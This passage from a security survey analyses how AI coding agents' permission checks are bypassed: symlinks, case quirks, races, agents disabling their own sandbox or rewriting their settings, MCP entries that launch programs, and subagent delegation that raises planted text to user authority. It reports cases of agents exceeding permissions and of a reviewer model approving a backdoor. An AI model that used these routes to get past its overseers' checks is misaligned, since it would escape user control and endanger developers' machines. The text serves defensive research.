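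Cursor had a similar flaw until 2026. According to *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* in NVD, the US vulnerability database, Cursor converted a path to canonical form before writing. If the conversion failed because the target did not exist or was unreadable, Cursor fell back to the original path and wrote without approval. The flaw is scored 9.3, or "critical", in the record, and Cursor fixed it in version 3.0. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default, a failed conversion should block the write. Creating new files requires an exception, but only when nothing, not even a link, exists under the requested name.

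Symbolic links can also defeat rules about individual files. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), Claude Code before version 1.0.120 ignored these links when it applied deny rules, so it could open a file through one even if the user had forbidden access to that file. Four months later, GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) recorded the same effect in versions before 2.1.7.

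A sandbox doesn't necessarily prevent this. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a flaw in which commands inside Claude Code's sandbox could create links to places outside the workspace. When Claude Code later wrote to such a path, it followed the link, using a process that ran outside the sandbox. Claude Code was therefore a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its wider rights to complete a write that the sandboxed command could not.

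### Upper and lower case

By default, Windows and macOS treat `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` as the same file, unlike most Linux systems. Cursor asked for confirmation before its agent changed certain settings files, but it recognised those files by their exact spelling. Lakera, the security company that reported the flaw, explains that if a request used different capitals, Cursor treated the file as new and unprotected and skipped the prompt. The operating system then wrote to the protected file. An unnecessary `.` in the path had the same effect.

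According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944*, an attacker could exploit this flaw through prompt injection to run code on the developer's computer. Some of the protected files determine which programs Cursor starts. Version 1.7 fixed the flaw by normalising paths and ignoring case when comparing them. MITRE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025) reports the same type of error in Cursor's separate command-line agent.

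Cursor had also missed naming rules other than case. *Cursor's Sensitive File Modification can Lead to NTFS Path Quirks* (GCVE, November 2025) reported that quirks of NTFS, the standard Windows file system, defeated the same protection in versions up to 1.7.44. Cursor fixed those in version 2.0. A check that imitates a file system's naming rules has to imitate all of them. Asking the operating system whether two paths lead to the same file is safer, but this works only once the protected file exists.

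Lakera concludes more broadly that guardrails should judge an action's intent rather than its syntax. In this case, though, comparing the names correctly would have triggered the prompt whatever the request's intent.

### Files that change after the check

A check can identify the right file and still fail if the file changes before the program opens it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. For example, a harness might find that `/work/shop/report.txt` is an ordinary file and approve a write to it. If another process replaces the file with a link to a file outside the folder before the write begins, the write goes to the linked file instead.

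The gap between check and use may last less than a millisecond. If the harness stops to ask a person, the gap lasts until that person answers, and a command the agent started earlier may still be running in the background. Checking the path again just before the write shortens the gap but doesn't close it. To close it, the harness can open the file first and check the opened file before using it, or have the operating system's kernel enforce the folder limit while it follows the path.

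Rashidi describes TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks used to measure such races in agents more generally, including cases where a web page changes after an agent has read it. Researchers combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and the merging of separate tools, which reduced the share of runs containing a race from 12% to 8%. Most of the vulnerable sequences therefore remained. The figures count opportunities for an attack rather than successful attacks.

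Rashidi traces these races to a wider habit of checking authorisation once and then trusting it indefinitely. The survey also compares them to CVE-2025-59536, the flaw in Claude Code's trust prompt. The comparison is loose because the project's code ran before the user decided, whereas in a race something changes after a valid check.

### From one file to the user's account

Writing a single file outside the permitted folder can be enough to take over an account, because some files control what the computer does later. These include scripts that run at login, lists of scheduled jobs and the list of keys accepted for remote login. The programs that read these files will act on an attacker's text as part of their normal operation, so the attacker doesn't need a second bug.

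Beber demonstrated this harmlessly by having the Filesystem server write a macOS file that starts programs at login. Calculator opened when the user next logged in. In Cursor, according to NVD, an attacker could overwrite the helper program that sandboxes commands, so later commands would run without the sandbox. The attacker gains the rights of the account that wrote the file. This is usually the developer's account, but if someone has started a tool server as root, the same flaw gives the attacker control of the whole computer.

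Even a tool with a narrow purpose can be dangerous if it saves files. AWS's August bulletin *CVE-2026-18953* (2026) describes a flaw in a tool server for converting old code. One of the server's tools, which fetched results, could write files outside the intended folder.

### GhostApproval

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, reports tests of six coding assistants against symbolic links. The test project contained a link named like an ordinary settings file, and the project's setup instructions asked for an edit to that file. The user only had to ask the assistant to set up the project. All six assistants could be led to files outside the project, but they differed in what they showed the user and when.

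| Assistant | What happened | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote the file, then offered an Undo button | AWS deployed a fix on 27 May (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Claude Code | Asked for approval under the link's name, then wrote to the target | Anthropic rejected the report, but later versions show a warning |
| Augment | Read and wrote through links without asking | Augment acknowledged the report but announced no fix |
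| Cursor | Showed the edit under the link's name and wrote to the target after the user clicked Accept | Cursor released a fix on 5 June (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | Showed the link's path in its permission dialog, then wrote to the target | Google deployed a fix on 22 May and was considering a CVE |
| Windsurf | Wrote the file before the Accept and Reject buttons appeared | Its developer, Cognition, acknowledged the report on 23 June but announced no fix |

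Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes the flaw as turning approval prompts into a rubber stamp. That description fits Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, whose prompts named the wrong file. Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment wrote to the file before the user could refuse. Augment also leaked data when the researchers asked whether the project contained any cloud keys. It followed a link to a file of fake credentials elsewhere on the computer and displayed them in the chat.

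Wiz rated the flaws in Augment, Cursor, Antigravity and Windsurf as critical and the one in Amazon Q as high. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) attributes the Amazon Q flaw, which affected plugins for four families of code editor, to missing validation of links. The only remedy AWS offered was updating to language server 1.69.0. In Cursor, Wiz saw a write after the user clicked Accept, while NVD describes a write without approval. These may be different effects of the same fault.

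In several tests, the model identified the danger in its reasoning. Claude Code described the supposed settings file as a symbolic link in its reasoning, yet the approval prompt read only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Amazon Q also recognised the link in its reasoning before the write went ahead. Beber had seen something similar with the Filesystem server, where Claude mentioned a possible security vulnerability after it had already read a forbidden folder. Such remarks don't block a read or write unless code in the harness acts on them. Wiz recommends that the harness resolve links before it displays a prompt, warn when the target lies outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user has agreed.

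Wiz belongs to Google, one of the six vendors, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes. But another company, Adversa AI, had already published a closely related result in May. *SymJack* reported misleading prompts in six coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex. In the attack it described, a file copy that looked harmless went through a link and overwrote the agent's own settings.

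### The dispute over consent

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report on 15 February, the day after Wiz submitted it. Anthropic argued that the user had chosen to trust the folder when Claude Code started and had then approved the edit, so a malicious link inside a trusted folder was outside its threat model (the attacks that the product aims to resist). Wiz called this position coherent but replied that consent needs accurate information. It said the user's consent is "formally present but substantively empty" if a prompt names a project file but the write goes to the list of accepted login keys.

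Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a developer who trusts a malicious project may soon run its code, which could do the same damage without any link. But a separate prompt for each edit only makes sense if trusting the folder doesn't already approve every edit, and the user can't judge an edit without knowing which file it changes. The argument also doesn't justify the behaviour of assistants that wrote before asking. Wiz overstates vendors' support for its position when it says that the majority fixed the flaw, since by its own count only three of the six had.

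The two companies also disagree about when Claude Code began to warn users. Wiz wrote that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files, and that Anthropic had declined to say whether the report prompted the change. Anthropic replied on 7 July that it had shipped the warning after an internal review, in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report. It said the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply. Yet Wiz lists version 2.1.42, which should already have had the warning, as affected. The warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested, but neither company has said so.

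The argument resumed in November over Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code, which has more than 30 million installs. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news article based on trade-press coverage, reports that a researcher found the approval prompt in version 2.1.322 of the extension still showed only the link's path, although the command-line version by then showed the real target. Anthropic reportedly answered that the prompt was a sufficient safeguard and that the details displayed in it were not part of the security control. The researcher asked why the extension requested approval for links at all if trust in the folder already covered them.

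Anthropic has treated other link flaws as vulnerabilities, including those in its deny rules, where the user had explicitly refused access. Its objection therefore applies only when the user has approved the action, not to all link flaws.

The researcher also pointed out that a link can enter a folder after the user has trusted the folder. Git can store links, so an attacker who takes over a colleague's account could add one to a shared project, and the user would receive it with the next update. In some permission modes, the extension can also rename files without approval, so it could give a dangerous link a name the user recognises as safe.

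Until Anthropic changes the extension, the researcher advises users to run `realpath`, a standard command that prints a path with any symbolic links resolved, before approving a request. Few people are likely to do that for every edit, and the link could still change after the command runs but before the user approves the request.

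## Settings and control interfaces the agent can change

If an agent can change the policy that a permission check applies, it can get a forbidden action through even when the check parses every command and path correctly. Harnesses keep this policy in settings files and each session's state, and many let the user manage both through a control interface. Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof covers the files, the session state and the interface. If an agent's assigned permissions *P* include even one action that rewrites the policy, the agent can grant itself the permissions it lacks and so, in effect, do anything in its ambient authority *U*.

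Developers can create this situation without noticing. Suppose the harness in the earlier example stores its project settings inside `shop`, the folder the agent is allowed to edit. The agent can then edit the settings too.

### How an agent could switch off its sandbox in DeepSeek Harness

In August 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running coding agents on a developer's computer. It gained more than 215,000 GitHub stars within weeks, according to OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533*. The developer works in a browser page, which sends requests to a control interface, a small web service on the same computer. The harness runs the agent's shell commands in a sandbox that lets them write only to the workspace and temporary folders. But OX Security found that a single command run inside the sandbox could turn it off. To exploit this, an attacker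 only had to plant text that led the agent to issue that command.

The control interface didn't ask callers for a password or secret token. It accepted a request if the Host header, where the client names the server it wants to reach, named the local computer or a host on the user's list. This check was meant to stop hostile web pages, and it worked against DNS rebinding, an attack in which a page changes the address behind its own domain name so that the visitor's browser sends requests to a program on the visitor's computer. The browser still puts the page's domain in the Host header, and the page can't alter it. Other programs can write any Host header, so they could pass the check. The source code included a comment that the check "is not an auth layer", according to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026).

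As the documentation stated, the sandbox restricted where commands could write files but did not restrict reading or network access. Commands inside it could therefore reach the control interface over loopback, the internal connection that programs on one computer use to communicate. The harness also gave the agent's shell the interface's address and the current session's identifier.

Approval prompts did not catch the call either. The harness prompted the user only when a command requested wider access than the session already had, and the call to the control interface did not request any. Instead, it switched the session to a mode named "danger-full-access" and changed the approval setting to "never", so later commands ran outside the sandbox without a prompt.

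The table covers each choice separately. The reason for the header check comes from the source code, and the others are likely reasons.

| Design choice | Why it was tolerable alone | Effect of changing only this choice |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication on the control interface | Programs on the developer's computer normally have the developer's rights already | The interface would have refused the agent, if the agent could not read the secret |
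| Trust based on the Host header | It kept out hostile web pages | Checking the connection's real address would not have stopped the agent, which ran on the same computer |
| Local networking left open | Agents often need to start a web application and test it | The agent could not have reached the interface |
| No approval for ordinary commands | The sandbox limited the damage they could do | The user would have seen the command, but might have approved it |
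| No approval for changes to the session's setting | The user normally made these changes, so a prompt would have repeated the question | The user would have had to confirm the change |

The missing authentication was acceptable only if every program on the computer was as trustworthy as the developer. The agent's commands ran in a sandbox because they could not be trusted that much. But DeepSeek left local networking open in the sandbox, so those commands could reach the interface and get the same access as the developer.

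The public records attribute the flaw to the header check. VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness &lt; 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing* scores it at 9.4 and classes it as CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision. It says the server checked the header instead of the connection's actual origin. This explains how a remote attacker could pose as a local user, but not how the agent escaped the sandbox. The agent's request came from the same computer, so checking its origin would not have blocked it.

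DeepSeek Harness would not listen on all network interfaces, so a remote attacker could reach the control interface only if the user had forwarded it, for example through a tunnel, a proxy or an editor. Forwarding usually makes requests appear to come from the user's own computer, so checking their origin would probably not have kept the attacker out. Once connected, the attacker could control the agent and download every stored conversation without a key. On 25 August, 凤凰网's *突发！DeepSeek Harness被曝存在极危漏洞* (2026) reported that the Chinese security company QiAnXin had separately disclosed this danger and scored it 9.8. In the attack QiAnXin described, the attacker registered a false model provider with the harness and used it to control the agent's tools. QiAnXin had seen no real attacks by then, although demonstration code was already public.

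### The control test, the log and the fix

OX Security ran a control test to show that the sandbox had been working before the escape. It started two sessions on one computer with the same default settings and gave both the same command, which wrote to a folder outside the workspace. The only difference was that one session had first used the control interface to remove its limits. That session wrote the file, and the sandbox blocked the other. The test didn't measure how often planted text would lead a model to use the control interface this way.

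The session log contained no approval request and listed "user" as the source of the policy change. The harness could not distinguish the agent's shell from the person at the keyboard, so an investigator reading the log could have concluded that the developer had switched off the sandbox.

OX Security reported the flaw to VulnCheck on 24 August. DeepSeek released the fix in version 0.1.2-alpha.1 on 27 August, and OX Security confirmed on 30 August that it worked. VulnCheck published the CVE on 8 September. OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026) lists four affected releases, the last of them 0.1.1-rc.2. The first fixed version of the harness on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, is 0.1.2-alpha.2.

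DeepSeek's response looks slower when measured from the first public warning. *Vulnerabilidad DeepSeek Harness* (Blanco, 2026), citing the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that users posted the technique in DeepSeek's GitHub discussions on 13 and 14 August, about two weeks before the fix.

After the fix, the harness requires a secret instead of trusting the Host header. It prints a one-time token at start-up, and the user's browser exchanges the token for a cookie that identifies its later requests. The harness can tell the user's requests from the agent's only as long as the agent cannot obtain the token or the cookie. The affected release let sandboxed commands read any file the user could read. If the new version still does, the agent could obtain these secrets if the harness or browser stores them in readable files.

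Other defaults would have limited the damage. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs its agent with network access off unless the user changes this. If such a restriction also covers local connections, the agent can't reach an unprotected control interface. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* recommends running its harness in a dedicated virtual machine or container. This would still confine an agent that switched off the inner sandbox, but only for users who follow the advice.

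### Settings files in the agent's workspace

GitHub Copilot had a simpler version of the same problem, in which the agent could edit a settings file instead of using a control interface. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how text planted in source code, a web page or a GitHub issue could lead the agent to add one line to the editor's settings file, creating the file if none existed. The line turned off all confirmations and took effect immediately, so the agent's next shell command ran without asking the user. Wiz describes the setting as an experimental feature that also removed confirmations for web browsing and other privileged actions.

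The flaw is CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft scored it 7.8, reported no known exploitation, and rated further exploitation "less likely", according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025). The attack required some action by the user, such as asking the agent to work with the poisoned material. According to GCVE, the flaw affects Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* acknowledges that a poisoned conversation can expose access tokens or confidential files, or run code without the user's explicit consent.

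The official record classes the Copilot flaw as CWE-77, command injection, which describes the effect better than the cause. The flaw arose because Copilot treated a change to its own policy as an ordinary file edit that needed no approval. DeepSeek Harness's flaw has a different CWE number, so a search by weakness type would not return both.

The cause is clearer in the flaw in Sourcegraph's Amp, whose agent also edited its own settings. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies it as a failure of tamper resistance but not of complete mediation. Even if the check had examined every command Amp tried to run, the attack would still have worked, because the agent had written the policy that the check applied.

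One remedy is to ask the user before any change to a settings file, but changing the capitalisation of a path bypassed Cursor's prompt, and the SymJack attack bypassed others with a symbolic link. A prompt attached only to the harness's editing tool also doesn't cover changes made through shell commands. Loading settings only at start-up is weaker still, because the agent's change takes effect in the next session, when the user may have forgotten the task that caused it. If the policy is kept outside the sandbox, the harness doesn't have to recognise every possible way of writing to it.

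### Project settings that apply before the user agrees

Some settings come with the project. This is useful for teams because everyone who downloads the code gets the same tools and rules, but it also lets the project's author configure the harness on someone else's computer. When a user first opens a project, the harness therefore prompts them to say whether they trust it. Claude Code had two flaws that applied after the user opened a project but before they answered.

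The first, CVE-2025-59536, let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Rashidi reports that version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw and notes that it mattered only when someone started Claude Code in an untrusted folder. That is a weak limitation, because the prompt is meant to protect users in untrusted folders. The second, CVE-2026-21852, let a malicious project extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed trust. It scored 7.5, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

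An attacker can use a project's settings to steal a user's key without running any code. Harnesses send the key with each request to a model, so if a project's settings can change where those requests go, the harness will send the key to whatever server they specify. A safe harness has to ask whether the user trusts a project before applying any of its settings, including ones that look like connection details. Both flaws were in Claude Code's start-up process, so training the model to resist planted text would not have fixed them.

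GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Deepseek-Tui package* (2026) describes related flaws in CodeWhale, another coding agent. A settings file in a downloaded project could name files elsewhere on the user's computer, and CodeWhale would copy their contents into the instructions it gave the model. CodeWhale also had a tool that ran Python code chosen by the model. The tool's code marked it as never needing approval, which overrode the user's approval policy, so the agent could run Python without changing the policy first.

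### Why adding a tool server can mean running a program

An MCP tool server can run on the same computer as the harness or on another computer that the harness reaches over the network. In the local arrangement, called STDIO, the harness starts the server and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. The settings entry for a local server therefore contains a program name and its arguments. The harness starts whatever program is listed there, even if it isn't a tool server.

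An agent that can add a local tool server can therefore run any program with the harness's rights. Even an agent without shell access could gain it by writing one settings entry. If the harness starts tool servers outside the sandbox that confines the agent's commands, the agent also escapes the sandbox.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 17 affected products, three of them unnamed, and groups them by how an attacker could supply the entry.

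| Way in | Examples | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A web page for adding tool servers | LangFlow, LiteLLM and nine others | Anyone with access to the page could name any program |
| A page that accepts only certain programs | Upsonic, Flowise | The permitted programs had options that ran other commands |
| The agent's own settings file | Windsurf | Planted text led the agent to add a server, which Windsurf started without asking |
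| A page that offers only network servers | DocsGPT, LettaAI | The software behind the page still accepted entries for local programs |

Some of the web products required a login, but Bisheng let anyone register, and LangFlow issued access tokens through a public address. In these products a stranger could run programs on the company's server without involving an agent. The Windsurf flaw, CVE-2026-30615, is the one in which the agent exceeded its own permissions.

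OX Security found that agents in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot could also change their MCP settings. The vendors did not consider this a vulnerability because their products asked the user for approval at least once before the edit. OX Security objected that a user may approve the edit without knowing its contents or purpose. Wiz made the same objection to the prompts for symbolic links.

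### Design flaw or intended behaviour

OX Security traces all 17 cases to the software development kit that Anthropic publishes for MCP. The kit passes the program name and arguments to the operating system without restricting them, and every product built on it inherits this behaviour. OX Security calls this a systemic command injection vulnerability. It also cites five flaws that other researchers reported independently, in products including Cursor, LibreChat and MCP Inspector.

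OX Security reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour expected. It names Anthropic, LangChain, Amazon and Nvidia among the organisations that rejected its findings, and summarises their replies without saying which vendor gave which. Some said the system is designed to let users run code. Others said their software only carries messages, so the developers who build on it are responsible for security. Still others pointed to sandboxes. OX Security accepts that these would protect other users' data, but says they would not stop an attacker from using the server for free computing power.

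There is a strong case for treating it as intended when users edit their own settings on their own computers. The feature exists to start programs, and cleaning the input cannot separate a wanted program from an unwanted one. OX Security's results also count against restricting the list of allowed programs. Upsonic and Flowise both did this, and both restrictions failed for the same reason that allowing `go test` allows almost anything. Only the application built on the kit can check who may add a server, because the kit has no information about who is asking.

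OX Security's argument works better as a criticism of the kit's design than as a report of one vulnerability. When so many teams expose the same feature to strangers, some of them probably did not realise that a form for adding tools also let people run programs. Anthropic could make this mistake harder to make by requiring developers to switch on local servers explicitly, which would have helped products such as DocsGPT that never meant to offer them. It wouldn't help a harness such as Windsurf, which needs local servers and so has to ensure that only the user can add one.

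### How tool output can gain the authority of a user

Permission decisions also depend on how the harness labels text. It marks each piece of text it gives the model as system instructions, a message from the user or the result of a tool. Developers train models to give the most weight to system instructions, then to the user's messages, and little or none to instructions inside tool results. Some harnesses also use automatic permission review, in which a second model decides whether to allow an action, partly by checking the conversation for evidence that the user asked for it. Both protections fail if the agent can make the harness mislabel text.

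He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, call this instruction privilege escalation. They define three levels, with tool below user and user below system. Let *L*₀(*c*) be the level at which a text *c* first reaches the model, and *L*ₖ(*c*) its level after the harness has carried it into a new context *k* times. Escalation has occurred if

*L*ₖ(*c*) > *L*₀(*c*).

The most common route is delegation. An agent reads a file, which enters the conversation as a tool result. The agent then delegates part of the work to a subagent, a second copy of the model with a fresh conversation. The harness presents the delegated task to the subagent as a user message, so if the task came from the file, its text has moved from the tool level to the user level. The same thing can happen when a harness stores a long-term goal or scheduled task and later returns it as a user message. Text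 reaches the system level if the agent installs a custom subagent, because the harness loads that subagent's settings as system instructions.

He et al. give an example from Codex. The main agent refused to start a server whose source code plainly showed it was a backdoor. When the main agent instead delegated the job to a subagent, the subagent started the server. With automatic review on, the reviewing model rated the action as high risk but still allowed it, on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action", though the user had approved nothing. As in DeepSeek Harness's log, the software attributed something the agent did to the user.

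The main experiment covered six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. Each agent had to set up and start a simple to-do application from an attacker-controlled project. The researchers tried to achieve 13 harmful objectives, such as leaking a service key, deleting a database and adding a lasting remote login. They left the harmful code in readable Python so that no attack could succeed just because the model failed to understand disguised code. They tested nine configurations: all six harnesses with unrestricted execution, and the three that offer automatic review in that mode as well.

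| Measure | Tool to user level | Tool to system level |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives achieved in each configuration | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13, with the harmful code in a separate script |
| Mean success reported | 97.3% | 80.3% |
| What the mean counts | Attacks that succeeded once the text had reached the user level | Successful attacks as a share of all attempts |
| Success per attempt, by configuration | 31.7% to 100% | 61.9% to 100% |

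The two means measure different things and are not directly comparable. The nine per-attempt rates for the first form average about 65%, compared with 80.3% for the second. The 80.3% seems to be measured after the attacker has already installed a subagent. He et al. report installation success rates separately, ranging from 46.2% for Claude Code to 100% for Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode.

The attacks succeeded much less often when the harmful code appeared openly in the subagent's system instructions instead of being hidden in a separate script, achieving only 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration. In that setup, Claude Code refused all 13 objectives in both modes, while OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, carried out all 13. When the code was hidden in a separate script, turning on Codex's reviewing model, which inspects newly added code, reduced the success rate per attempt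 from 100% to 72.2%.

For comparison, He and colleagues tried three published attacks that leave the planted text at the tool level. With unrestricted execution, the best of these achieved seven objectives on Gemini CLI, one each on Qwen Code and OpenCode, and none elsewhere. All three failed under automatic review. The comparison probably favours the new attack, because they adapted its delegation instructions to the models. For example, Claude Code tended to refuse direct orders to delegate, so they gave it general advice in a separate file.

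A subagent also starts without the main agent's earlier conversation, so it may obey partly because it has seen less of the evidence. Tests of delegation alone cannot separate this effect from the effect of the label. The tests of stored goals and scheduled tasks strengthen the case for the label, because none of their four routes used a subagent, yet all 13 objectives succeeded on each one.

He and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because the harness, not the attacker, raises the text's level. But the attack still begins with planted text that leads the agent to delegate, so it is ordinary prompt injection made more effective by a harness flaw. Under automatic review, the attack also escalated the agent's permissions, because the false label made the permission check allow actions it should have refused. With unrestricted execution, it only changed the agent's behaviour,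 because the agent could already take every action involved.

A harness could prevent this by keeping a text's original label wherever the text is copied. This is straightforward for a stored goal copied word for word from a file, but harder for a delegated task, which the main agent may write by combining the user's request with what it has read. If every such task takes the lowest trust level among its sources, a subagent has reason to ignore legitimate tasks too. Labels for private data also accumulate as texts are combined.

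## Libraries and parsers that run data as code

A permission check can correctly approve a tool call and still miss what the call does. Suppose an agent asks to search for hotels in a city, and the policy allows searches. If the search library pastes the city name into a line of program code, whoever chose the name can include code in it. That code runs after the check and never appears as a separate tool call.

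Security researchers call this a taint-style flaw. Untrusted data reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, without first being made safe. In an agent, the data may be a value the model wrote or content the agent read.

Injected code runs with all the rights of its process, because the operating system cannot distinguish the library's own instructions from ones that arrived in a city name. It bypasses the harness's permission check, so it can open files or start programs directly. It can also read the process's memory and any secret keys in its environment variables. An agent whose only tool searches a list of hotels has a small set of assigned permissions *P*, but a successful injection gives the attacker the process's whole ambient authority *U*.

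The table lists four routes by which data becomes code, with one case for each.

| Route and case | Input | Faulty step | Resulting access | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a query from strings: Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030 | A search value written by the model | Pasting the value into Python code | Any command open to the agent's process | Permit only simple constructs in the code |
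| Evaluating expressions: Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Code submitted for validation | Executing function definitions to check them | Any command open to the server's process | Require a login |
| Restoring serialised objects: LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Fields in a model's response | Treating marked data as a trusted object | Secrets, and new objects of approved classes | Escape the marker and tighten the defaults |
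| Decoding media: vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | A link to a video | Writing past the end of a block of memory | Any command open to the server's process | Update the decoder and hide memory addresses |

### Queries built from strings

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated CVE-2026-26030 on a hotel-finding agent, which handled a normal request as follows.

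1. The user asked for hotels in Paris, and the model called the search tool with the value `Paris`.
2. Semantic Kernel wrote a one-line Python function as text. The function compared each hotel's city with the value, which stood between quotation marks.
3. Python's `eval` function turned the text into working code, and the framework used it to narrow the list of hotels.

Only the quotation marks separated the value from the code. A search for the Italian city of L'Aquila would have broken the filter, because Python would have read the apostrophe as the end of the name and the remaining letters as code. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that led the model to search for a city name containing a quotation mark and some Python code.

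The developers had foreseen the danger and added a validator that parsed the line into a tree before evaluation, rejected anything except a one-line function, and searched for names on a list of dangerous ones. The framework then ran the function without Python's usual built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past all these protections with code that started from an ordinary Python object and followed the links between Python's classes to the part that loads modules, using several names missing from the list. A single prompt opened Calculator on the computer running the agent. The attack required the in-memory data store with its default filter, where Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), also places the flaw.

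Version 1.39.4 permits only comparisons, arithmetic, fixed values and similar constructs, along with a short list of safe functions. Anthropic also replaced a blocklist with an allowlist when it repaired Claude Code's command filter. The framework still evaluates a line of text as code, so its safety depends on its allowlist being right. A filter that compared the city with the value directly would have no code to inject into. Parameterised queries give SQL databases equivalent protection, because the program sends the query and the values separately and the database never parses the values as commands.

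In the same article, Microsoft disclosed a second Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, which fits none of the four routes. The framework has a plugin that runs an agent's Python code in a cloud sandbox, and helper functions on the host computer copy files in and out. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool for the model. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and the helper did not check the path. Planted text could make the agent write a script in the sandbox and download it to the Windows startup folder, where it would run at the next login.

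NVD classes the flaw in that attack as path traversal, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) describes it as an arbitrary file write, with a score of 9.9. No component mistook data for code. A permission check could have stopped the attack, because the download was a visible tool call with a suspicious path. In the hotel attack, the only thing to check would have been a search with an odd city name. Microsoft fixed the file flaw in version 1.71.0 by hiding the helper from the model and adding a path check for developers who call it themselves.

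### Checking code by running it

Langflow is a web application for building agents from visual components. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) reports that the security company Horizon3 found that anyone, without logging in, could send the server Python code for validation. The server executed each function definition in the code to check whether it was valid.

When Python executes a function definition, it stores the function for later use but immediately evaluates some parts, including the default values of the function's arguments and any decorators, which are expressions that modify the function. If a default value is an instruction to print a greeting, Python prints the greeting even if nobody calls the function. An attacker could put any other instruction there. Sunkavally used a decorator to retrieve the name and password of Langflow's superuser, which amounts to administrator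 access to the application.

Langflow 1.3.0, released in March 2025, put the validation service behind a login, but the service still executed the code. Sunkavally points out that Langflow lets every logged-in user run code on the server by design, with no sandbox, so the fix only blocks people without a login. The server could have checked for syntax errors by parsing the code without executing it.

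A year later, another Langflow service, which builds agents that their owners have made public, had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-33017. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33017*, the service accepted a caller's own version of an agent in place of the stored one and executed the Python code inside. Aviral Srivastava, who found the flaw, traced it to the same call that executed code in the 2025 case, as The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) reports. Public agents have to work without a login, so Langflow could not simply repeat its earlier fix. By then, according to CISA, attackers were exploiting the 2025 flaw.

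Neither attack on Langflow requires a model, because the attacker can contact the server directly. An agent that can send web requests to the server could exploit the flaws in the same way.

### Data restored as a trusted object

Programs often serialise objects, converting them into text that can be stored or sent, and later restore them from that text. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, marks the objects it serialises with a reserved key, `lc`. When the code that restores objects finds this key, it builds the object described alongside it.

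LangChain's serialising functions failed to escape ordinary data that contained this key, so the restoring code did not recognise it as data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, gives fields in a model's response as the most common attack route. An attacker could use prompt injection to put the key in such a field, and LangChain would serialise and restore the field while streaming the response. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if it only restored text that it had serialised itself.

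By default, the restoring code could also fill in secrets from environment variables. Cyata (2025), the security company that found the flaw, showed that an attacker could obtain these secrets without seeing any of the model's output. One approved class made a web request as soon as LangChain created an object from it. The attacker could choose the address and have a secret included in the request. That class came from LangChain's package for Amazon's cloud services, which is not among the three trusted packages listed in the advisory.

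For full code execution, an attacker also needed the application to fill in a prompt template that LangChain had restored. A prompt template is text with gaps for a program to fill in. Templates in the Jinja2 format can also contain expressions, so filling in an attacker's template can run Python code. Cyata suspected that a more direct path existed but had not confirmed one. The evidence therefore supports theft of secrets more firmly than control of the process, although a stolen cloud key may be as useful to an attacker.

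LangChain published the advisory on 24 December 2025, with fixes in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The serialising functions now escape the marker. The restoring functions accept fewer classes by default, no longer read secrets from the environment unless a developer enables this, and block Jinja2 templates. The new defaults broke some existing applications, but they limit the damage if another marker gets through.

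OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (July 2026) described older parts of LangChain that still restored objects using an overly broad list of classes. The release that fixed this also fixed a gap in how LangChain recognized secret markers, which GitLab says let an attacker's data avoid escaping. LangChain has to keep exceptions to escaping consistent because it stores ordinary data and instructions for building objects in the same format. Storing them separately would remove the need for escaping.

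### Videos that overwrite memory

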